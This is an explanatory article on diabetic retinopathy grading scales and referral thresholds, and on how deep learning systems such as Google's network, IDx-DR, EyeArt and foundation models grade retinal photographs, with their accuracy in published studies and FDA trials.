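# Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy and how physicians use its grades

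## Diabetic retinopathy, its grades and the decisions that depend on them

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have some degree of DR, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. It remains a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. Eye specialists and trained technicians examine the eye or a photograph of the retina and grade the severity of DR. Deep learning systems, neural networks trained on large sets of photographs, can now assign these grades too.

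### What diabetes does to the retina

Years of high blood sugar weaken the walls of the retina's capillaries. The first visible sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary that appears as a red dot in a photograph. Weak vessels also leak blood, which forms hemorrhages, and fats from the plasma, which settle as yellow deposits called hard exudates. Other capillaries close, and the tissue they fed runs short of oxygen. Cotton wool spots (pale patches of swollen nerve fibers) are one sign of this. More worrying signs are venous beading, in which a vein swells and narrows along its length like a string of beads, and intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which are irregular, widened vessels within the retina.

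Retinal tissue that is short of oxygen releases growth signals, chiefly a protein called vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF). In the last stage of the disease, these signals make new vessels grow. The new vessels are fragile and can bleed into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. Scar tissue that grows with them can pull the retina away from the wall of the eye. Ophthalmologists call disease with new vessels proliferative DR (PDR) and the earlier stages non-proliferative DR (NPDR).

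Fluid can also leak into the macula, the central part of the retina used for reading and recognizing faces. The resulting swelling is called diabetic macular edema (DME). Graders record DME separately because it can occur at any stage of DR, so an eye with few lesions elsewhere may still be losing central vision.

Most people with diabetic retinopathy notice nothing for years, because the damage is painless and mostly spares the center of the macula until late. In *Thirty-Two Years Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Single Centre*, Codicè, Sanavia and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records of 18,161 patients screened at a clinic in Turin between 1991 and 2022. Among patients without cataract, visual acuity stayed good enough to cause no symptoms, or only minor ones, up to the stage just before new vessels grow. Patients who wait for symptoms therefore tend to seek care late, when treatment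 can save less of their sight.

The case for screening is that diabetic retinopathy (DR) damages the eye before it causes symptoms, and treatment can work during that period. England started a national programme of retinal photography in 2003. By 2009–10, according to the *Retinal Physician* review, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. In Turin, 514 patients had laser treatment after screening found advanced retinopathy. Their median acuity declined only slightly over about five years, as it did in matched patients without DR. Neither result comes from an experiment. Diabetes care improved over the same decades, and the Turin study had no unscreened group. Codicè and colleagues describe the long-term evidence as one national programme and a few older reports. That is limited support for a nearly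 universal recommendation, though the reasoning for early treatment seems sound.

### The severity scales

The most detailed scale in use comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large US trial of laser treatment. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a grader assesses 21 kinds of lesion in each of seven photographic fields per eye, and a computer program converts the results into one of 14 levels. Level 10 means no DR, and level 85 means advanced proliferative disease. The ETDRS investigators followed 3,711 untreated eyes and measured how many at each level progressed to PDR. Trials and US device studies still use the scale because each level has a measured risk. It is too laborious for a clinic, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology notes that the vast majority of physicians managing patients with diabetes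 do not use it.

A group of 31 specialists from 16 countries set out a simpler version in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). This International Clinical DR scale has five steps, which researchers usually number 0 to 4. The table compares it with the ETDRS levels and the English grades, in which R stands for retinopathy.

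| International grade | Lesions | ETDRS levels | English grade | Referable, if there is no DME? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no apparent DR | None | 10 | R0 | No |
| 1, mild NPDR | Microaneurysms only | 20 | R1 | No |
| 2, moderate NPDR | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | 35, 43, 47 | R1 at level 35, R2 at 43 and 47 | US: yes. England: from level 43 |
| 3, severe NPDR | Any part of the 4-2-1 rule, no new vessels | 53 | R2 | Yes |
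| 4, PDR | New vessels, or bleeding into or in front of the vitreous | 60 and above | R3 | Yes |

The 4-2-1 rule grades disease as severe if there are more than 20 hemorrhages in each of the four quadrants of the retina, definite venous beading in at least two, or prominent IRMA in at least one. The rule requires fewer quadrants for beading and IRMA because they best predicted new vessels in the ETDRS and a large population study in Wisconsin.

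Grade 2 is by far the broadest grade. It includes anything from an eye with microaneurysms and one small hemorrhage to an eye just short of severe disease.

England's grading guidance, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, updated in December 2025, divides R2 into lower risk (R2L) and higher risk (R2H), with the 4-2-1 rule as the boundary. It also separates active proliferative disease (R3A) from disease that laser treatment has stabilized (R3S). It grades macular disease separately, as M0 if absent and M1 if referable. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) shows that the same grade name can differ in meaning between countries, with R3 meaning severe non-proliferative disease in Scotland but new vessels in England.

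### Where the referral line falls

Referable DR is disease serious enough to send the patient to an eye specialist. In the United States, the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) recommends prompt referral for moderate NPDR or worse and for any DME. The trial behind the country's first autonomous screening device used the same threshold: ETDRS level 35 or higher, or DME, in at least one eye. The device's label calls this "more than mild" DR.

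England's screening programme refers patients graded R2, R3 or M1, and R1 includes retinopathy up to ETDRS level 35. A patient with a few microaneurysms, three blot hemorrhages and a healthy macula would be grade 2 on the international scale, and an American doctor would refer them. An English grader would record R1M0, because R2 starts at eight blot hemorrhages, and the programme would invite the patient back for another photograph in a year.

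Both choices are defensible. The English guidance reproduces ETDRS estimates that 6.2% of eyes around level 35 progress to PDR within one year, compared with 11.3% around level 43 and 20.7% around level 47. A country that reliably photographs people every year can reasonably monitor the first group without referring them. Where patients may not return, a doctor has more reason to refer early. The difference matters a good deal when comparing algorithms, because "referable" in an American study includes many mildly affected eyes that would not count as referable in an English one, and those borderline eyes are the hardest to classify.

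DME adds a second complication. An ordinary photograph does not show the retina's thickness, so graders infer swelling from exudates near the center of the macula. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional scan of the retina, shows the fluid itself. Under England's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, a microaneurysm or hemorrhage close to the center counts as M1 only if the eye's best acuity is 6/12 (20/40) or worse, a rule that a network cannot apply if it receives only the photograph.

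### Who makes each decision

A grade can inform four decisions, made by different people: when to photograph the patient again, whether to refer, how urgently a specialist should examine the eye, and whether to treat.

In England, a screener tests the patient's vision, puts in drops to widen the pupils and takes two photographs of each eye. A trained grader, usually not a doctor, marks the lesions on a form, and software applies fixed rules to turn the marks into a grade. A second grader checks every patient in whom the first found any DR, plus 10% of the rest. *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* also provides for an arbitration grader. If the grade is referable, the programme's clinical lead, or a senior grader under the lead's supervision, makes the final decision on referral. The patient and the family doctor each get a letter.

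The grade then fixes the route:

- R0 and R1 without macular disease go back to routine photography, every two years if the last two tests found no DR and every year otherwise.
- R2L goes to a surveillance clinic, which can photograph the eye again at intervals of a few months.
- R2H goes to a hospital eye service as a routine referral.
- R3A goes to the hospital as an urgent one.

An R2L eye is thus "referable" on paper and yet may never reach a hospital doctor.

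The United States has no national screening programme. Patients usually have a dilated examination by an optometrist or ophthalmologist, who grades the eye and decides what to do in the same visit. Alternatively, a nurse or assistant in a primary care office photographs the retina, and a remote reader or an authorized algorithm grades the photographs. The primary care doctor then has to arrange any referral and make sure the patient goes. The American Diabetes Association accepts this approach if the programme provides a pathway for timely referral, and calls for an in-person examination when the photographs are of unacceptable quality.

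A retina specialist chooses the treatment after examining the eye again, usually with OCT, and considers the patient's vision as well as the severity of the disease. Laser treatment makes small burns in the outer retina, which lowers its demand for oxygen and so reduces the stimulus for new vessels. Anti-VEGF drugs, injected into the eye, block the signal for vessel growth and can reduce swelling in the macula and shrink new vessels. Vitrectomy, the main operation, removes the vitreous gel along with blood and scar tissue that pulls on the retina. The evidence for each treatment differs by type of disease, and a screening photograph rarely gives enough information to choose among them.

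### How researchers measure accuracy

Accuracy means agreement with a reference standard, the grade that a study treats as correct. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, and 100 of them have referable DR by that standard.

| | Referable DR | No referable DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

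Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Some papers report the false positive rate instead, which is 100% minus specificity.

To interpret one patient's result, a doctor needs the predictive values rather than sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared patient does not have it, here 810 of 820, or about 99%. Both depend on how common the disease is. If 300 of the 1,000 people had referable DR and the system had the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would rise to 79% and the negative predictive value would fall to about 95%. The same software can therefore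 refer mostly patients without the disease in one clinic and mostly patients who have it in another.

Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the operating threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A clinic uses only one threshold, so a high AUC does not guarantee good results at that threshold.

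Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* that England requires its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable DR. There is no separate standard for proliferative disease (R3), which is odd because a missed R3 can blind an eye within months, while missed pre-proliferative disease (R2) usually will not.

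The reference standard also has weaknesses. Expert graders often disagree. Rudnicka and colleagues used the final human grade for the worse eye, but nobody rechecked nine in ten of the cases in which the first grader found no DR, so any DR the first grader missed was usually recorded as "no DR" in the reference standard. As they acknowledge, this makes the human graders look more accurate than they are in any comparison with software.

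### Three ways to use an algorithm

In autonomous use, the system's result is used without a clinician reading the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first such device, IDx-DR, in April 2018, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. UPI (2018) reported that the software tells the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. The software therefore makes the first two of the four decisions and leaves urgency and treatment to others. Two more systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since received FDA authorization. Autonomous use suits a country where, according to *Retinal Physician*, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes keep up with recommended eye examinations. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily, and a missed case goes unnoticed for at least a year.

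In triage use, the system clears low-risk cases and people grade the rest. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, and Rudnicka and colleagues assessed eight commercial systems for the same role in England. A false alarm does little harm in triage, because a human grader checks the photographs before anyone contacts the patient. A miss is as serious as in autonomous use, unless graders also recheck a sample of the cleared cases. A triage system should therefore use a low threshold for flagging cases, but not so low that it saves the graders no work.

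In assistive use, a clinician sees the system's output, such as a grade or a map of suspicious areas, and makes the decision. The clinician may catch the system's errors or accept them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice automation bias. The goal is complementarity, meaning that clinician and algorithm together are more accurate than either alone. Researchers cannot tell whether this happens from the system's own sensitivity, so they run reader studies, in which clinicians grade the same kind of images with and without the software's help.

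## How a network turns a retinal photograph into a grade

Autonomous, triage and assistive systems all start with the same computation. Software checks that the photograph is usable, converts it to a standard form, runs it through one or more neural networks and compares the resulting number with a threshold. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an optimization program gradually changes the parameters until the function's outputs agree with the grades people gave a large set of photographs. The arithmetic is fairly easy to follow, but getting good grades for training and testing is much harder.

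### Preparing the photograph

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known system of this kind, built at Google. Its first steps are typical. A retinal camera produces a round image of the retina on a black background. Software finds the edge of the circle, trims the border and resizes the image so that every retina has roughly the same diameter. It also rescales the brightness values, which reduces the differences between cameras. In Google's larger test set, the software failed to find the circle in 17 of 9,963 images.

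Resizing a photograph removes detail. A camera may produce an image thousands of pixels across, but Google's network took an input of 299 by 299 pixels. At that size, a microaneurysm can cover one pixel or less.

The quality check can be a separate program or an extra output of the grading network. Researchers can leave ungradable images out of the accuracy figures or count them as referable because the patient needs an examination anyway. Gulshan and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways and got noticeably different results.

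### From pixels to probabilities

Most grading systems of the past decade use a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of perhaps three by three weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. The early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and spots. Later layers take those results as input and respond to larger, more complicated patterns. The final layer produces one score for each grade.

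These scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the score for grade $k$, the probability of that grade is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{z_j}}$$

Here is one photograph worked through with invented scores.

| International grade | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no DR | 2.0 | 0.404 |
| 1, mild | 1.5 | 0.245 |
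| 2, moderate | 1.6 | 0.271 |
| 3, severe | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 4, proliferative | −1.0 | 0.020 |

Training needs a measure of how wrong this output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where $y$ is the grade that the human graders gave. If they called this photograph moderate, the loss is −ln 0.271, or about 1.31. Had they called it free of DR, the loss would be only 0.91, because the network gave that grade a higher probability. A confident correct answer brings the loss close to zero.

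The slope of the loss with respect to each score is $p_k - 1$ for the correct grade and $p_k$ for every other grade. If the correct grade is moderate, training therefore pushes the moderate score up with a strength of 0.729 and the "no DR" score down with a strength of 0.404, while the proliferative score hardly moves. Back-propagation then calculates how much each parameter in the earlier layers contributed to the error, and the optimizer adjusts them all slightly. Training repeats these steps many times for every image.

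Google's network had 22 million parameters. Its developers started from a network already trained to classify everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. This sped up training and improved the results compared with starting from random values.

### From probabilities to a decision

There is more than one way to turn the five probabilities into a grade. The obvious method is to take the most probable grade, which for the photograph above is 0. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's later system, which uses a cascade of thresholds instead. The system checks proliferative disease first, then severe, moderate and mild, and assigns the first grade whose probability reaches its threshold. With thresholds of, say, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for the three worst grades, the same photograph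 is grade 2.

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades, so it penalizes calling a healthy eye proliferative no more than calling it mild if the correct grade gets the same probability. Some developers therefore train the network to output one continuous number. The grader in *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), for example, is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the human grade, and the software rounds the output to the nearest grade from 0 to 4. Squared error pulls a prediction toward the average of the plausible grades. For the photograph above, that average is 1.05, which rounds to grade 1. So the same probabilities can yield grade 0, 1 or 2, depending on a design decision that a clinic may never be told about.

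For referral, the exact grade matters less than the total probability at or above the referral threshold. The American threshold is moderate disease (grade 2), so the total is 0.271 + 0.060 + 0.020 = 0.351. An English programme could not calculate its total from these numbers, because its threshold falls within grade 2.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) includes a real photograph much like the invented one. A panel of specialists agreed that the eye had moderate DR. The model's highest score was for no DR, but the model also gave some weight to moderate DR. A system that reports only the top grade would leave out the score for moderate DR.

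Developers usually train several networks and average their outputs, since individual networks make somewhat different errors. Suppose ten networks give this photograph referral scores between 0.26 and 0.44, with an average of 0.34. The system refers the patient if the average exceeds the operating threshold, so it would refer this patient at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.50. Developers choose the threshold using images with known grades. To get 97% sensitivity, they set it at the score that 97% of the referable images exceed.

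A doctor who read a score of 0.34 as a 34% chance of disease would overestimate the risk in ordinary screening, because disease is more common in the training images. Google's team deliberately included extra abnormal images in the training set, and 28.1% of the images with complete grades were referable, compared with 7.8% in a test set from ordinary screening. If a network's scores matched the frequencies in the training set and the patients differed in no other way, a score of 0.34 would mean a chance of about 10% in the screening population. The software can still rank patients correctly and apply a sensible threshold.

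### Two early systems and their results

Google's 128,175 training photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening network, and three eye hospitals in India. A pool of 54 US-licensed ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each image between three and seven times. One grader did 20 images and another did 62,508.

The network gave separate yes-or-no outputs for moderate or worse DR, severe or worse DR, referable DME, and whether the image was fully gradable, instead of using a five-way softmax. Separate outputs suit the disease because DME is not on the severity scale. The team used 80% of the images to adjust the parameters and the other 20%, the tuning set, to make design choices and decide when to stop training. The final score was the average of the scores from ten networks.

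Gulshan and colleagues tested the trained network on two sets of photographs. EyePACS-1 had 9,963 images from 4,997 patients, and eight ophthalmologists graded each image. Messidor-2, a public set from three French hospitals, had 1,748 images from 874 patients, and seven ophthalmologists graded each image. The majority vote was the reference standard. The researchers had chosen two thresholds for the network's output beforehand, one to match the ophthalmologists' specificity of roughly 98% and one to reach 97% sensitivity.

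| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1, gradable images | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1, gradable images | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2, gradable images | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2, gradable images | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| EyePACS-1, ungradable counted as referable | High specificity | 90.7% | 93.8% |
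| EyePACS-1, ungradable counted as referable | High sensitivity | 96.7% | 84.0% |

The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2. Both thresholds held up quite well on new images, which does not always happen. Higher sensitivity brought more false positives. On EyePACS-1, 617 of the 767 images flagged at the high-specificity threshold (80%) were truly referable, compared with about 55% at the high-sensitivity threshold.

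The last two rows of the table are closer to what a clinic would see. More than one in ten EyePACS-1 images were not fully gradable, and counting them lowered specificity at the sensitive threshold from 93.4% to 84.0%. The test was favorable in other ways too. EyePACS-1 came from the same screening network as much of the training data, and the ophthalmologists who set the reference standard had helped grade the training images. Gulshan and colleagues called for a test with independent experts.

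A system from Singapore followed in 2017, a convolutional network trained on 76,370 photographs from the national screening programme. Two senior graders, who were not doctors, had graded each image, and a retinal specialist had settled their disagreements. The network also learned to detect glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, two other common causes of blindness that a screening programme should not miss. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, published in 2026, the network achieved an AUC of 0.936 for referable DR on nearly 72,000 later images from the national programme.

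That is lower than Google's figure, but the test was more realistic. The images came from routine screening, only about 3% were referable, and the researchers counted ungradable eyes as referable. They set the threshold in advance for 90% sensitivity. On the later images, the system reached 90.5% sensitivity and 91.6% specificity, measured against a retinal specialist's grades. The programme's own graders had almost the same sensitivity, 91.2%, but much higher specificity, 99.3%. So at 3% prevalence, about a quarter of the eyes the system flagged had referable disease, compared with about four-fifths of those the graders flagged. The developers suggested using the system for triage, with human graders rechecking the eyes it flagged.

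### Networks that look for lesions first

Neither of these systems contains an explicit description of a hemorrhage. In this approach, which developers call end-to-end learning, the network receives pixels and a grade, and training determines everything in between. Human graders, by contrast, typically decide whether there is any retinopathy, then look for the lesions that define the grade, and then assign a severity level or set aside an image they cannot read, according to *HierarchiRetina* (2026).

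Software can follow that order as well. Before deep learning, engineers wrote programs that computed features of each lesion, such as its size, shape and color. IDx-DR uses newer methods but still looks for lesions first. It has separate detectors for different kinds of lesion, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. *HierarchiRetina*, a recent research design from Brac University in Bangladesh, also includes a stage that outlines the lesions.

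The main argument for lesion detectors is that people can check how the system reached a grade. Developers can test each detector, such as the one for hemorrhages, on its own, and can often trace a mistake to the detector responsible. A doctor can compare the detected lesions with the photograph. Detecting lesions first also makes it harder for the system to rely on something irrelevant, such as a mark that one brand of camera leaves on its images. However, someone must label individual lesions, which takes far longer than grading a whole image, and the system can use only the lesions its designers thought to include.

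End-to-end networks avoid that restriction, but their developers understand less about how they work. Gulshan and colleagues thought their network probably learned to recognize lesions, but they could not say which features it used, and allowed that some might be ones doctors ignore or do not know about. Heatmaps color the areas of the image that most influenced the output, but they only partly show which features a network used.

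End-to-end learning has been more accurate. Gulshan and colleagues cite two earlier automated systems on Messidor-2, one with 96.8% sensitivity and 59.4% specificity, the other with 93.8% and 72.2%. Their own system had 96.1% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity. The gap in specificity is large, but the reference standards differed and Gulshan's team had far more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

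### Why the labels are the hard part

A network learns to reproduce its graders' judgments, and graders disagree most about referable images. In the EyePACS-1 test set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the images that the majority called non-referable, but on only 19.6% of those it called referable.

To investigate the reasons, Krause and colleagues had three retinal specialists grade 1,958 new photographs independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists rarely raised false alarms (specificity was around 99%), but they caught only 74% to 82% of the images with moderate or worse DR. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion. Experts outside the group would probably have agreed with the consensus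 even less, since these three had helped decide it.

The team also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of them, artifacts such as lens dust that resembles a lesion for 20%, and disputes over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage for 16%. If there are no other lesions, that last distinction determines whether the disease is mild or moderate and so, in the United States, whether the patient needs a referral. The specialists also found that the written definitions were unclear in places, such as when numerous hemorrhages amount to severe disease, and had to agree on more precise rules of their own.

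Adjudicating a whole training set would be too expensive. Krause and colleagues trained on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and adjudicated only the 3,737 images in the tuning set. They also enlarged the input from 299 by 299 to 779 by 779 pixels, used a newer network architecture and trained it to predict all five grades. The table shows the AUC for moderate or worse DR on the new photographs, measured against two reference standards.

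| System | Majority vote of specialists | Adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same design, 779 by 779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New system with all changes | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Higher resolution accounts for a good part of the gain, which makes sense because the smallest lesions vanish at 299 pixels. Most of the benefit came by about 450 by 450 pixels. Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated grades with much of the remaining improvement, but they did not train an otherwise identical system without them, so the contribution of better labels is uncertain. They may also have helped indirectly, by revealing an improvement that developers would otherwise be likely to discard. Higher resolution raised the AUC for detecting mild or worse DR from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the adjudicated grades, but seemed to help by less than 1% when judged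 against a majority vote.

An earlier experiment by Gulshan and colleagues fits this explanation. Adding more grades per image to the training set made no difference, but cutting the tuning set to one grade per image reduced performance, measured as specificity at 97% sensitivity relative to the best result, by 36%. Random errors in training labels tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of images, while the same errors in the tuning set can lead developers to choose the wrong design or threshold.

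Systematic errors do not cancel out. If most graders miss faint microaneurysms, the network learns to miss them too, and testing it against the majority vote of similar graders will not reveal the problem. Networks also learn their graders' conventions. EyePACS graders view three photographs of an eye and give the whole eye one grade. Krause and colleagues assigned that grade to each photograph, even if the worst lesion was visible in only one.

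The graders had to infer DME from hard exudates near the center of the macula, so the network learned to find exudates. "Near" meant within two optic disc diameters of that center in the adjudicated tuning set, but within one in the test set. The system wrongly flagged 97 images for DME, compared with 17 for the ophthalmologists' majority vote. This difference in definitions may account for some of the system's false positives.

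The new system agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual ophthalmologist did. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large errors more heavily, was 0.84, and the ophthalmologists' ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. But when the system was wrong, it mostly graded too high. Of the 56 images on which it differed from the consensus by two grades or more, it graded 53 too high. It called 74 of the 125 mild images moderate and only 43 mild. This comes from the threshold more than from the labels, because the team had set the system for very high sensitivity, which puts doubtful cases above the referral line.

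### Pretraining and general models

Since then, many researchers have tried to reduce the need for expert grades. Developers train a foundation model on a very large set of ungraded images, then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller graded set. RETFound, the most widely used foundation model for the retina, was trained by masked autoencoding. The software hides a large part of each image and the network has to fill it in from the rest, which requires it to represent vessels, the optic disc and other structures. According to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, RETFound's training set had about 904,000 retinal photographs and 736,000 OCT scans. A smaller successor, RETFound-Green, was trained on 75,000 public images.

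A network can also learn from clinical records. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes ReVision, a model trained to match 485,980 photographs with the reports specialists wrote about them. ReVision could then detect diseases in photographs when given only the diseases' names, with an average AUC of 0.946 on 12 public benchmarks.

It is less clear that pretraining on retinas gives better grades. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (October 2025) lists an AUC of 0.943 for RETFound on DR after further training with graded images, and 0.822 on IDRiD, a public Indian set. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on ten public datasets, keeping each pretrained image network fixed and training only a simple classifier on its output. For referable DR, networks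 pretrained on ordinary photographs had an average AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.697 for those pretrained on eye images. The gap was widest on photographs from a handheld device in Brazil. This comparison tests only what pretraining provides, and full retraining might have helped the retinal models more.

General multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in words, need no training by the user, but their threshold for reporting disease is often poorly set. Barakat and Lotter (2025), in *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether photographs showed referable DR. On the 103 IDRiD test images, its yes-or-no answers raised no false alarms but missed half the patients who needed referral (100% specificity, 50% sensitivity). MedGemma, a small medical model from Google that anyone can download, had 92% sensitivity but 41% specificity.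 GPT-4o also gave each image a severity score, and its AUC of 0.78 suggests that a lower cutoff would have detected more disease. MedGemma's AUC was 0.87.

Newer versions did better on the easier task of telling any DR from a normal retina, which is not the referral decision. Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task in *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. The table gives accuracy, the share of all images a model classified correctly, on the 516 IDRiD images and on a second public set, DeepDRiD. The last two models had further training on IDRiD, and the others had only a written prompt.

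| Model | IDRiD | DeepDRiD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google, general) | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, general) | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (Google, medical) | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| MedSigLIP (MedGemma's image network) | 94.8% | 80.2% |
| EyeCLIP (eye images and text) | 85.8% | 72.8% |

Every model lost accuracy on the second set. After further training on IDRiD, RETFound had a sensitivity of 98.4% but a specificity of 0.8% on that set, so it classified nearly every healthy eye as diseased. Two-thirds of the IDRiD images show DR, and a model trained on 516 such images can easily end up with a threshold that works poorly on other data.

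Some of these models have already been replaced, and the general ones are improving quickly, so these figures will become outdated. For referable DR, the general models in these studies had not matched a specialized network from 2016. MedGemma's best AUC in Barakat and Lotter's tests was 0.95, on a selection of 175 Messidor-2 images. The 2016 network, Google's original system, had reached 0.990 on the full set after training on more than 100,000 photographs that ophthalmologists had graded several times each.

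## How accurate the systems are on new patients

Ordinary clinics are a harder test for these systems than a public set of photographs, because the camera operator may be inexperienced, some patients have cataracts, and the developer has already chosen the threshold for a positive result. Developers have tested their products under such conditions mainly to win regulatory approval. Independent teams have since run several products on the same patients, and the products' accuracy differed far more than one would expect from the approval trials.

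### The trials behind US authorization

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, software made by a company that Abràmoff founded. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers locked the software before the trial began. After four hours of training, existing clinic staff took four photographs of each patient for the software to analyze.

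For the reference standard, expert photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images given to the software, along with OCT scans. The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for major DR trials, then assigned ETDRS levels and looked for DME.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had referable disease, meaning ETDRS level 35 or higher, or DME. The system flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the 621 other patients. The researchers adjusted the results statistically, partly because they had recruited extra high-risk patients, and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The targets, which the company had discussed with the FDA in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

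The system flagged every patient at level 43 or higher, including all 16 with proliferative disease. The 25 patients it missed therefore had level 35 disease or DME. In England, a patient with level 35 disease and a healthy macula would not count as referable. So the 87.2% sensitivity mostly reflects performance on borderline patients.

The figure leaves out 73 people who completed the trial without a usable result. The software rejected the photographs of 33 of them, ten of whom had referable disease. The other 40 had no complete grade from the reading center. If all 40 grades had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

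A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop. The laboratory graders had only the photographs the software analyzed, so they could not count disease outside the frame or swelling without exudates. Clinic staff also took poorer photographs than professionals, and the trial did not select cases in the way that makes laboratory sets easier. Even so, in older studies ophthalmologists examining patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same ETDRS standard, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different.

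OCT showed swelling at the center of the macula in 19 patients, but the reading center had recognized it from photographs in only six of them. The software flagged 16 of the 19. It may have flagged some of them for other lesions, since it gives a single result for DR and DME together.

The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or older with no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The authorization created a new device category, retinal diagnostic software (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*), so later companies could win clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt in August 2020 (FDA, 2020). It first cleared AEYE-DS in November 2022 (RegDataLab, *510(k) K221183*) and cleared it again in April 2024 for use with a handheld camera (Healio, 2024). On July 2, 2026, it cleared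 a fourth product, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR (FDA, 2026), but most reviews cover only the first three.

| System | Patients recruited | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% of patients |
| EyeArt, without dilation | 942 | 96% | 88% | 97.4% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 531 | 93% | 91% | 99.1% of patients |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 365 | 93% | 89% | over 99% of patients |

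The newer systems appear more accurate, but the trials differed. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that only six of the EyeArt trial's 15 centers were primary care clinics. Six were general eye clinics and three were retina practices, where disease is probably more advanced and easier to detect.

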